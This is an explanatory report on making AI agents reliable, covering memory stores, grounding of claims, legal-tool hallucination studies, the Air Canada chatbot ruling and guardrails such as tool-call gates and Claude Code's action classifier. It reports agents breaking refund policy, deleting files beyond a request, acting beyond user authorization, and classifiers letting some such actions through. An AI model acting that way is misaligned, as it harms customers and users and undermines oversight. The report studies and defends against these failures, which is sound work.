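If an agent stores a wrong rule in memory, it makes the same mistake every time a search returns that rule. An agent without the rule would make mistakes too, but a random misreading in one run wouldn't make the same misreading more likely in the next. The repeated mistake is easier to diagnose once someone looks, but running the task again won't reveal it because the results agree with each other.

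Removing the entry on Friday may not end the problem. If the agent saves each finished case, the store now holds 40 records of customers who received refunds on the second day. Each appears to be a success, and the next search can return one of them.

Xiong and colleagues observed this kind of spread in controlled runs with three agents: one answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one classified network attacks. They gave each agent a starting set of correct examples and varied only the rule for adding new cases. Under the "Checked against the truth" rule, the researchers compared each output with the known answer as a substitute for careful human review.

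| Success rate (%) | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add every case | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add what is right when checked against the truth | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing in all three, though only barely for network attacks. To test whether bad records were the cause, the researchers repeated the driving runs with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and under the two looser rules the gap between the original and corrected runs widened as they went on.

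The effect of deletion depended just as much on the judge. Removing records with a poor history of use raised success by 1 to 4 points when the judge had the correct answers. With the language model as judge, the same rule raised success by less than a point on health records and lowered it by 3 points on driving and nearly 8 on network attacks, because the model sometimes removed useful examples. Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, which is long out of date, so the exact scores no longer matter much. The underlying reason for them is that models imitate the examples in their context, which is probably still true.

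A stored error can cause worse harm than an overpayment. In *ExpGuard*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent with an unverified note that routine cleanup means clearing the whole workspace. When the user asks it in a later session to remove only temporary files, the agent follows the note and deletes project files as well. To test whether a particular entry caused a failure, they restore the task to the moment before retrieval and run it twice, once with the original entry and once with its instructions reworded so that they no longer direct any action. The two runs otherwise start out identical. An airline could use the same test to check whether a stored entry caused a suspicious refund.

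### Keeping a judgement attached to each memory

Most systems that check a memory do so only once, when deciding whether to store it. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the result of the check with the memory and reuses it whenever the system retrieves, merges or retires memories.

After each task, MemGuard has a language model verifier score the run from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether the agent completed the task, the evidence supports the result, the actions were valid, and the lesson would apply elsewhere. MemGuard uses the model's probabilities for each possible score, rescales the results to between 0 and 1, and averages them into a single reward. If the reward falls in a doubtful middle range or the scores conflict across criteria, the verifier reviews the run twice more, once focusing on evidence and once on risk. A memory entry becomes active only if the reward is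 at least 0.70 and a separate confidence score is at least 0.60. MemGuard stores lessons from failed runs in a separate pool and presents them to the agent as warnings, so that it doesn't follow them as instructions.

The experiment covered four benchmarks and four models, each with five repeats. All methods processed the same tasks in the same order with the same limits on steps and retrieved text. The comparisons included ReasoningBank, an earlier system that turns past runs into general strategies, and a version that used the verifier only once as a filter. Two of the benchmarks and two of the models give a fair picture:

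| Average success (%) | No memory | ReasoningBank | One-time filter | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks, Qwen-3.5-Plus | 44.2 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Web tasks, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 56.4 | 63.1 | 67.8 | 69.1 |
| Terminal tasks, Qwen-3.5-Plus | 60.8 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 67.4 |
| Terminal tasks, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 68.4 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 75.7 |

MemGuard had the best average in all 16 combinations. Wang and colleagues conclude that one-time filtering is not the main source of the gain. That fits the terminal tasks, where the filter added almost nothing for these two models, but it fits the web tasks less well. There, the filter alone supplied at least 70 percent of the improvement over ReasoningBank for three of the four models, all but Qwen-3.5-Plus.

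The verifier makes mistakes. The researchers read 800 of its decisions and agreed with 86 percent for one model and 83 percent for another. In an audit of 60 runs that it had wrongly approved, later controls stopped 38 from becoming active memories, but 22 got through. When the researchers corrupted 30 percent of the verifier's labels at random, MemGuard lost 0.3 to 2.6 points less than the one-time filter. Random corruption is a mild test, though, because a verifier that always misreads the same fare rule would approve the same bad entry every time.

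These are also averages over many tasks, so MemGuard might make an agent more consistent from run to run, or only more often right.

### Processed memories and plain search

The more a system processes its memories, the more chances it has to lose information. He et al. compared 11 memory systems with the simplest alternative, which cuts the raw history into pieces and searches them. Across three benchmarks and three models, the memory systems beat two rounds of plain search in only nine of 99 comparisons, and a single round in 22. Because both approaches kept the history, the test casts doubt on the value of rewriting it rather than on the value of memory itself.

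The researchers traced the losses to two causes. Some facts disappeared or changed when the systems wrote their summaries. In Memory-R2, only 73 percent of the individual facts the researchers tracked came through without any loss. Other facts remained but became harder to find, because the systems had split them across entries, buried them in unrelated text or reworded them so that they no longer resembled the question. Searching the raw history alongside the processed memory recovered much of the loss. With Qwen3.6-27B, it raised SimpleMem's score on LongMemEval from 73.6 to 82.8 percent, slightly above the 81.4 percent for plain search.

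Their test of changing models matters more for predictability than the averages do. They built memories with one model and used another to answer questions from them. Switching the answering model changed the scores of many systems more than it changed the score of plain search. An airline that replaces its model twice a year would have more to retest if it relied on processed memories.

Plain search has some advantage on these benchmarks because many of the answers appear word for word in the history. Condensing long records into short strategies helped on web tasks, as it did in the MemGuard experiment. On tasks that involve calling tools, including τ²-Bench, several memory methods did worse than retrieving similar past runs, although He and colleagues tested this only with a small model. *Memoria-Bench* uses questions about complete agent records of up to millions of tokens, including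 how a state changed over time, so simple lookup should work less often.

### Memory shared by several agents

When several agents use one store, an error by one can reach all of them, and so can information that only one of them should see. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose that every write carry five things:

*w* = (*a*, *c*, *s*, *t*, *p*)

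Here *a* is the agent that wrote the entry, *c* is the content, *s* is the scope that determines who may read it, *t* is its place in time, and *p* is its provenance, which records where the information came from and what it replaced. A search would filter by permission and resolve conflicts between versions before returning results. In the airline's case, a payments agent could read that a customer had confirmed a cancellation without seeing her medical reason for it.

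Margalit and colleagues also measured how closely MemClaw, a commercial memory service that several of them built, follows this design. They used one customer account and invented data, and had no other system to compare MemClaw with.

Provenance tracking worked best. In a test of 50 chains of four entries, with each entry derived from the one before, all 50 could be traced back to the start with the right author at every step.

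Access control was weaker. Agents searched for entries outside their permitted scope 164 times, and the service returned the forbidden entry in 72 of them. In a separate test, none of 80 searches from another group of agents found a shared fact, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. An agent could also fetch another group's entry directly if it had the identifier, because the code checked only which customer account the agent belonged to. The operator fixed the fault in fetching by identifier the next day, and the service then refused all 36 unauthorized attempts, but the 72 leaks had come through search.

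When two contradictory facts both got into the store, the service marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But it had already rejected 206 of the 400 writes, because a filter for duplicates runs first and "the refund window is 24 hours" looks almost identical to "the refund window is 48 hours". Some of the rejections were due to repetitive test data, and the team could not separate the two causes. If an airline tried to correct Monday's wrong rule, the service could still reject the correction as a duplicate. Margalit and colleagues propose checking for contradictions before duplicates, but they did not test the change.

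### When to run without persistent memory

Tests of an agent stay valid for longer if it has no persistent store. Pan and colleagues argued that evidence of reliability may no longer hold after someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool. A store that grows every day changes part of the prompt every day, even though nobody decided to change it. Without a store, staff can also investigate a bad refund by running the same request again under the same conditions, instead of reconstructing what the store contained at the time.

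The case against keeping memory between tasks is strongest when tasks are short and separate, the agent can look up the facts in a database, and nobody can reliably judge which past cases went well. Routine refunds are an example. The agent needs the purchase time and the current policy, but it can look up both, and a remembered copy of either may be wrong. It still needs a working record during each task to complete it safely.

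On web tasks, Gemini-3.1-Pro's success rate was 13 points lower with no memory than with MemGuard. Without memory, an agent that skips a check has nothing to stop it from skipping the check again until someone edits its instructions.

A fixed store avoids some of that. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, a small, fixed set of correct examples did better than a store that saved everything. An airline could review a set of procedures, freeze it, test the agent with it, and replace it on a schedule, as it would other software. The agent would then be unable to use lessons from new mistakes until the next release.

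## Grounding: tying claims and actions to sources and current records

Grounding ties a claim or an action to a source or a current record that someone can check. When the airline's agent tells a customer that refunds are available within 24 hours, the claim is grounded if the airline's policy supports it. When the agent pays her refund, the action is grounded if it is based on the state of her booking at that moment. A claim about policy may stay grounded for months, but an action can lose its grounding in seconds because other people and programs change the same records.

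Memory and retrieval both supply information, but neither guarantees grounding. A note the agent saved last week may be out of date. Retrieval may return a rule for a different kind of cancellation than the customer's, and the agent can quote it word for word and still give the wrong answer.

### From a question to a supported answer

Most systems ground their claims through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection of documents, and the model writes its answer from the passages the search returns.

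A careful system checks whether those passages are enough before it answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question *Q* and a context *C* as having sufficient context if and only if some answer *A′* is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*. For the refund, the context is sufficient only if it includes the purchase time as well as the policy and the current time. A context with two policy pages that give different time limits is insufficient unless it also shows which one applies.

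Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can do it while the agent is working. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 deliberately difficult cases. But under this definition, context can be sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, so an old policy page with a 48-hour limit would pass, just as the current page would.

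The system then cites its evidence. A useful citation identifies the passage behind each claim and the document's version, so that a reader can check the claim against the passage. If the evidence is insufficient, the agent should abstain, which may mean asking the customer for a missing detail, searching again or passing the case to a person.

Some questions also depend on what a word means in the company's data. "Within 24 hours of purchase" could count from when the customer reserved the seat or from when the airline charged her card, and a database may hold both times. A shared semantic layer stores one approved meaning for each term and links it to particular fields. Every agent and report then uses the same start time, even if the approved definition is wrong.

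### Reading the booking again before paying

Suppose the agent reads the customer's booking at 2:00 p.m., finds that she paid $240, and asks her to confirm the cancellation. Meanwhile, her husband, who is travelling with her, phones the airline, and at 2:04 an employee moves the booking to a cheaper flight and refunds $90. At 2:06 the customer types "yes". The agent's context still contains the 2:00 record, so it cancels the new flight and refunds $240. The airline has now refunded $330 on a $240 booking, even though the agent looked up every fact it used.

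Reading the record again just before paying would have caught the change. It would shrink the gap between reading and acting from six minutes to perhaps a fraction of a second, but another edit could still happen in that time. Database programmers prevent this with version numbers. If the agent read version 7 of the booking, it includes that number in its cancellation request, and the tool cancels the booking only if it is still at version 7. The staff member's edit has made it version 8, so the tool rejects the request. The tool compares the versions and makes the change as a single operation, so no edit can happen in between.

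After a rejection, the agent has to reread the booking and ask the customer to confirm again, because she had agreed to cancel a different flight for a different amount.

Payments complicate this, because they often run in a separate system that a version check on the booking doesn't cover. The cancellation tool could record the amount owed when it cancels, and the payment tool could pay only that amount, once. All this requires extra lookups and sometimes a repeated question, which is justified for a refund but unnecessary for a question about cabin baggage, since answering it changes no record.

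### Legal research tools with real citations

Law offers some of the best evidence on grounded claims because lawyers can check a citation against the case. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial legal research tools whose vendors had advertised that their use of retrieval avoided or nearly eliminated invented answers. The peer-reviewed version (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports the same main results.

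The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so they couldn't pick the questions that made the tools look bad. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They also checked the sources of correct answers. A grounded answer cited law that supported it, an ungrounded answer cited nothing for its main claims, and a misgrounded answer cited something that did not support it or did not apply. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded.

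| Share of answers (%) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 |

The legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, which hallucinated on 43 percent of questions. Practical Law's low rate overstates its reliability, because the tool gave incomplete answers to most questions. When it did answer fully, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, and neither was Westlaw's tool.

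Many of the errors involved real cases. One Lexis+ AI answer presented a California decision on vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it as support. A Westlaw answer stated that a court had recognized players' rights to things they made in the game Second Life, but the passage it relied on described an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner.

The tools failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20 percent of those from Westlaw, while reasoning errors contributed to 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's and 61 percent of Westlaw's. Better retrieval would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI much more. Magesh and colleagues also suspect that Westlaw's tool wrote its text first and then withheld citations to overruled cases to keep bad law out of its answers. If so, text based on those cases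 stayed in the answers without the citations readers needed to spot the problem.

The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, including some about overturned cases and some built on false premises, so these percentages don't estimate how often the tools failed in everyday use. Grading the answers also took judgement, though a fourth person, grading independently, agreed with the original label on 85 percent of a sample of 48 answers.

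Lawyers using such tools describe the same kind of error. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) recalled an answer about temporary insanity in Missouri that cited a case for something the case didn't say. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that a public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which include a real authority cited for a point it does not support. Checking only that the cited authority exists would not catch these errors.

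### What has changed since 2024

The products that Magesh and colleagues tested are now old. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), the company's advertising went from promising "hallucination-free" citations to promising fewer hallucinations. One attorney, who told a court that he had relied on the earlier promise, was fined $3,500.

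Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 test on the current products. The closest study to a retest is *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), from the same Stanford University group. The researchers put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states to the features that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for surveying state law, and to STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build. They compared the answers with a survey compiled by attorneys at the US Department of Labor.

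| Result (%) | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | True provisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58 | 50 | 91 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64 | 69 | 29 |
| Earlier RAG system | 66 | 57 | 81 |
| STARA | 83 | 76 | 87 |

The two commercial tools made different kinds of errors. Westlaw's tool found most of the provisions, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. For example, it said Alaska may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits and cited unrelated sections of the law. The LexisNexis tool missed about seven in ten provisions. Missed provisions are harder to catch than wrong "yes" answers because they come with no cited section for a lawyer to check.

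The comparison was not entirely even, because Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per question and the researchers had to leave out most of the background they gave the other tools. The task also differs too much from the 2024 one to show whether either company's products have improved.

Other studies report better results for retrieval. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a randomized trial from late 2024 in which 127 law students completed legal tasks. Students using Vincent AI, a tool with retrieval, made about as many hallucination errors as students with no AI, while OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no retrieval, introduced new ones. In July 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI tested three legal products and ChatGPT on 200 research questions and compared them with a group of lawyers (*VLAIR*, 2025). ChatGPT, which could search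 the web, was 80 percent accurate, the legal products 78 to 81 percent and the lawyers 69 percent. However, Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing, so the test doesn't show how accurate Westlaw or LexisNexis is.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of this literature, criticizes such studies for appearing slowly and measuring different tasks. The studies' results suggest that retrieval reduces unsupported claims, but that a tool with retrieval can still make a great many.

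### Declining to answer when the source is missing

Retrieval can make abstention harder. Joren and colleagues compared how often three models declined to answer with and without retrieved text:

| Questions declined (%) | Without retrieved text | With retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 18.6 |

Some of this fall is welcome, since retrieval made more questions answerable. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the retrieved text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all may make a model more confident.

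Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers. Leading models were right on 35 to 62 percent of such questions, partly from what they had learned in training and partly by guessing between two options. So the researchers combined the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence in a simple statistical model that predicts whether an answer will be wrong. The system abstains when the predicted risk is too high. Among the questions it answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percent for several models. It added nothing for one small model on the hardest set of questions, where that model was right less than a fifth of the time.

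An airline might accept 62 percent accuracy for questions about lounge opening hours, but it shouldn't pay refunds at that accuracy, no matter how many correct payments it would miss by refusing.

Those models were from 2024. In 2026, Demir ran a cleaner test of abstention on newer ones. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (the legal points a court decided) came from the cited case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Every question also had the option "none of the listed holdings".

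When the right holding was missing, the six ordinary language models still picked one of the others in 38 percent of cases at best (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86 percent at worst (the old GPT-4o-mini). Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30 percent of cases. Most of the models tested were small and cheap, and the ordinary ones ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

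Jev's caution also led it to choose "none" on 26 percent of the questions where the right holding was present, compared with under 8 percent for every ordinary model. Compared with Gemini, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong picks when the holding was missing but abstained needlessly at least 660 more times when it was present, or about five extra abstentions for every wrong pick avoided. The comparison is a little unfair to Jev, because some of those abstentions may have replaced a wrong choice rather than a right one.

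Whether five to one is a good bargain depends on what a mistake costs. Demir counts a wrong citation as *k* times as bad as an unnecessary review by a person. If *p* is the probability that the agent's answer is right, answering risks a cost of (1 − *p*)*k*, and abstaining risks a cost of *p*, for withholding an answer that would have been right. The agent should answer when

(1 − *p*)*k* < *p*, which is the same as *p* > *k*/(*k* + 1)

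If the two errors are equally bad, the agent should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as the other error, the agent needs to be about 91 percent sure. Demir knows of no measured value of *k* for legal research, and an airline would have to choose its own. The rule also works only if the agent's probabilities are well calibrated, and the airline tests on the Princeton dashboard suggest that nobody should assume they are.

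### A health-claims query with outdated definitions

Many business agents answer from databases rather than from documents like those in the legal studies. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes a healthcare client whose analysts could query insurance claims data in plain English. A clinical reviewer asked for readmission rates since January 2024 among patients with congestive heart failure on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people. The agent wrote a query that ran without errors and returned a believable figure.

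The reviewer found three mistakes in the figure. It included patients on Original Medicare, the government-run version. It also used an outdated set of diagnosis codes that left out newly added codes for heart failure, and it started a year too early.

This sort of mistake is hard to spot in a rate. Suppose the correct data covered 1,000 hospital stays with 200 readmissions, a rate of 20 percent. If the missing codes accounted for 150 of those stays and 45 of the readmissions, the agent would report 155 out of 850, or 18.2 percent. That figure looks plausible, and the team's evaluation of finished answers passed it.

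The agent had taken the number from the real claims records, so grounding in the ordinary sense would not have helped. The outdated codes came from the shared definition layer, which was supposed to define "heart failure". That layer also lacked the information to separate the two kinds of Medicare. Thoughtworks recommends tying each definition to the official revision it came from, naming a team to own it, and blocking the affected data when the definition and the revision no longer match. This would probably have stopped the first figure from reaching the reviewer, and a field for plan type would have fixed the mixed population.

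Thoughtworks traces the other two errors to the definition layer but doesn't explain the wrong start date. A current definition of heart failure would not have prevented that error. Catching it required a person or an automated check to compare the dates in the query with the dates in the request.

A consultancy published this undated account of one query to support a method it proposes. It does not report how often such errors happened before or after the client changed anything. The account does show that an agent can retrieve real data, calculate correctly and still answer the wrong question.

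### The Air Canada chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within the week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

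In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

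In the chatbot's reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to the correct policy, which ruled out claims after travel and so contradicted the sentence containing the link. By the standard Magesh and colleagues applied to legal tools, this was a false statement with a source attached. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

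Whether grounding would have prevented the error depends on how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal. If a language model composed the sentence, checking each claim against the linked policy page should have caught the error, since the contradiction was plain. But if the chatbot was repeating an answer that an employee had written in advance, the sentence would have passed a check against that source. Only a comparison with the policy page would have exposed the error, and the airline would first have had to decide which of the two texts was authoritative.

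### Faithful citations to wrong sources

If the policy page itself had been wrong, an agent that quoted it exactly and linked to the right paragraph would have misled Moffatt just as badly. The citation probably wouldn't have protected the airline, because the tribunal held that it makes no difference whether information comes from "a static page or a chatbot". But it would have made the mistake easier to fix, since staff could have traced the answer to one page and corrected it there.

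Even careful official sources have gaps. Afane and colleagues found that many of STARA's apparent errors were in fact omissions in the Department of Labor's survey. The survey listed ten states that had programmes to help unemployed people start businesses, or laws authorizing such programmes. STARA found five more states, including Maryland and Vermont, which had active programmes. An agent that accurately cited the federal survey would have told someone in Vermont that no such programme existed there. After the researchers corrected for these omissions, STARA's accuracy rose from 83 to 92 percent. They did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, so the 92 percent figure can't be compared with theirs.

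A source can also be accurate and still not apply. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable unless the cited authority supports that claim for the relevant place, date and court. Similarly, an airline's fare condition may cover only certain routes or tickets sold before a certain day.

An airline can deal with part of this by giving every policy page an owner, a start date and a list of the fares it covers, and by keeping replaced pages out of the search. That would stop an agent from citing last year's rule, but it would not reveal an error in this year's, such as 48 hours typed instead of 24. To find that error, somebody has to compare the page with an independent source. The omissions in the federal survey came to light this way, through comparison with STARA's results, which were drawn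 directly from the state laws.

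## Guardrails: limits on what an agent may do

An agent can find the right policy page, quote it correctly and still pay a refund that the page forbids. A guardrail is a limit on what an agent may take in, say or do, enforced by something other than the model doing the task. By this definition, an instruction in the prompt is not a guardrail, however firmly worded, because only the model itself enforces it.

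### Three ways to forbid a refund above $500

Suppose the airline wants staff to handle every refund above $500. It could put that rule in the agent's instructions, choose a model whose training makes it likely to refuse such payments, or change the payment tool so it rejects any request above the limit.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) measured how often an instruction alone fails to make an agent follow a rule. They gave agents 50 simulated airline tasks with the whole policy in the prompt, and counted the runs in which an agent broke at least one rule that code could have enforced. GPT-4o did so in 52 percent of runs and GPT-5 in 20 percent. Some simulated customers pressed for things the policy forbids, so ordinary customers would probably cause fewer violations.

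The newer model did much better, but training doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse. Even if a model approved only one forbidden refund in a thousand, an airline that received ten such requests a day would pay one about every hundred days, and nobody could predict which request would be approved.

The payment tool compares the amount with the limit and rejects the call if the amount is too high. The limit holds whatever the model decides, even if it misread the policy, believed a false story or never saw the rule, provided that every payment goes through the tool. If the agent can also issue travel vouchers, write to the payments database or ask another agent to pay, the limit covers only one of the ways money can leave.

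Amazon sells a product built on this idea, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call that passes through it, outside the agent's code (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). One sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* allows only one named user to use a refund tool, and only for amounts below $500. If a developer connects a tool directly to the agent, calls to that tool bypass the gateway and the rule is not applied.

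### What each type of guardrail can guarantee

| Type | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on inputs, outputs or actions | Nothing in a single case, only an error rate measured in tests | Whatever it misjudges |
| Permission list and narrow tools | The agent can't use a tool that is not on the list | Misuse of a permitted tool |
| Rule applied to each tool call | A call that breaks the rule doesn't run | Missing or badly written rules |
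| Read-only access | The agent can't change the records | Disclosure of what it reads |
| Isolated environment | Damage stays inside the environment | Anything the environment connects to |
| Cap on steps or spending | The run ends, and losses have a ceiling | Any harm below the cap |

All of these guarantees hold only if the software enforcing them works. The classifier, unlike the rest, is itself a model, trained or instructed to separate acceptable text or actions from unacceptable ones. Hong and colleagues call such checks neural guardrails and call checks in ordinary code symbolic guardrails.

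Anthropic's Claude Code combines several types of guardrail. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without further checks. Edits inside the project folder also skip these checks because version control can undo them. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier running on a separate model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't sway the decision.

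The classifier let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in a later test, the classifier blocked 89 percent of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands.

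Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 2.4 percent of those with the classifier and 6.3 percent of those where users approved actions themselves. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Narrow tools leave less for rules to cover. In a test with medical records, Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-5's two generic tools for sending requests to the records system with eight tools that each did one job. The share of runs with a violation fell from 39 to 23 percent before the team added any guardrail rules. Narrow tools also make exact rules possible. *Tether* (2026) considers a rule against uploading copies of a particular file. The rule can state this restriction directly when the agent has separate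 tools for writing and copying files, but can only approximate it when the agent uses a general shell, where every action arrives as a line of text.

Isolating an agent protects what is outside its environment, but the isolation takes work to set up and maintain. Anthropic describes its sandbox, an isolated space for running commands, as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires the network breaks the isolation. *Agentao* (2026) describes a layered design in which software allows a call, denies it or asks a person, and a sandbox beneath that software limits shell commands and file access.

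Caps are crude, but they work against failures that nobody has diagnosed. If a refund normally takes five calls to the model, one that reaches forty has probably gone wrong, and a cap can stop it before anyone knows why. But a spending cap has to be higher than normal spending. With 200 requests a day at $240 each, the airline's agent might properly pay out tens of thousands of dollars a day, so no sensible daily cap would have caught the ten improper refunds a day caused by the wrong rule in its memory.

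### A refund rule in code

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function that runs before a tool call takes effect:

*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The gate reads the same records that the agent can read, changes nothing and makes no call to a model. For the airline's $500 limit it could look like this:

```
function check_refund(request):
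    booking = read_booking(request.booking_id)
    if booking could not be read:
        return REJECT, "Booking unavailable. Try again or pass the case to staff."

    total = booking.refunds_already_paid + request.amount
    if total > 500:
        return REJECT, "Refunds on this booking would exceed $500. Pass the case to staff."

    return ALLOW
```

The limit applies to the total paid on the booking, because a limit on each payment would not cap the sum. The record of earlier refunds comes from the database, not the conversation. If the gate rejects the call, the agent receives the reason instead of a payment reference and can try something else, though agents vary in how they respond to refusals.

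If the gate can't read the booking, it blocks the payment. Letting the call proceed would suit a benchmark better than a payment system. Reddy and colleagues did that in their experiment whenever a gate itself crashed, so that programming errors would not block legitimate work.

The function enforces only the rules written into it. It would have allowed the earlier double refund of $330 on a $240 booking, because the total is below $500. Preventing that error requires another rule that compares the total refunded with the price paid.

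Some rules can't be checked against the booking alone. "Cancel only after the customer agrees" depends on the conversation, so the gate needs a trustworthy record of who said what. If the agent's own statement that the customer agreed could satisfy the rule, the model would again be enforcing its own limit. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied rules about sequences of actions to two existing security benchmarks and concluded that the rules' value depends as much on what the record of a run contains as on what the rule language can express.

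### Tests of enforced rules

Reddy and colleagues put four gates around GPT-4o-mini and ran it five times on each of τ²-Bench's 50 airline tasks. Average success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. The share of tasks completed in all five runs, which matters more for predictability, rose from 8 to 26 percent. A repeat with 15 new runs per task produced almost the same gain in average success. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but the team did not repeat that test, and the margin of error extends almost to zero gain.

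Blocking actions can raise success by alerting the agent to a mistake while it can still correct it. In 78 percent of the failures without gates, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error, as in the logged $104 refund. Nearly all of the gain came from a single gate, which checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 calls, all correctly. Gates did not help on retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many rules.

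The team wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so other requests could expose gaps in the gates. When the gates stop the agent, they also tell it why, and part of the gain may come from that information.

A language model can draft the code that enforces a written policy, but *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that running such drafts unchecked is unsafe. When given the policy "authenticate the user before any action", the model wrote a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. The NOMOS system tests each draft against the tool descriptions before using it. It repaired or rejected 37 percent of the airline drafts and 13 percent of the retail drafts for faults that would have kept them from working properly. AWS's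 product also converts plain-language policies into enforceable rules, so its customers have reason to test the results.

Yu and colleagues tried the surviving rules on an agent running a small open model, Gemma 4 26B:

| Calls that changed the database | Airline, no gate | Airline, with gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Broke the policy | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
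| Share that broke it | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |

The airline agent made almost as many permitted changes with the gate as without it, 113 compared with 119, so the fall in violations did not come from stopping useful work. Much of the violation rate without the gate depends on a strict reading of the rule that customers must confirm changes. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, that rate is 36.8 percent of airline calls.

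*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which can enforce rules about chains of events that span multiple agents. According to Yu and colleagues, FORGE raised success from 58 to 98 percent on six selected airline and retail tasks. Selecting tasks can greatly inflate such results. Reddy and colleagues tested gates that improved results by 12 points on all 50 airline tasks, but by 30 points on eight tasks chosen for the kind of error that gates prevent.

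Hong and colleagues report no violations once they enforced the rules in code. This follows from the design, because the same code defines and blocks violations. They also found no loss in task success, which the design did not guarantee. GPT-5's success rate on the airline tasks went from 68 to 70 percent, a difference well within chance, and its success rate as an in-car voice assistant rose from 59 to 72 percent.

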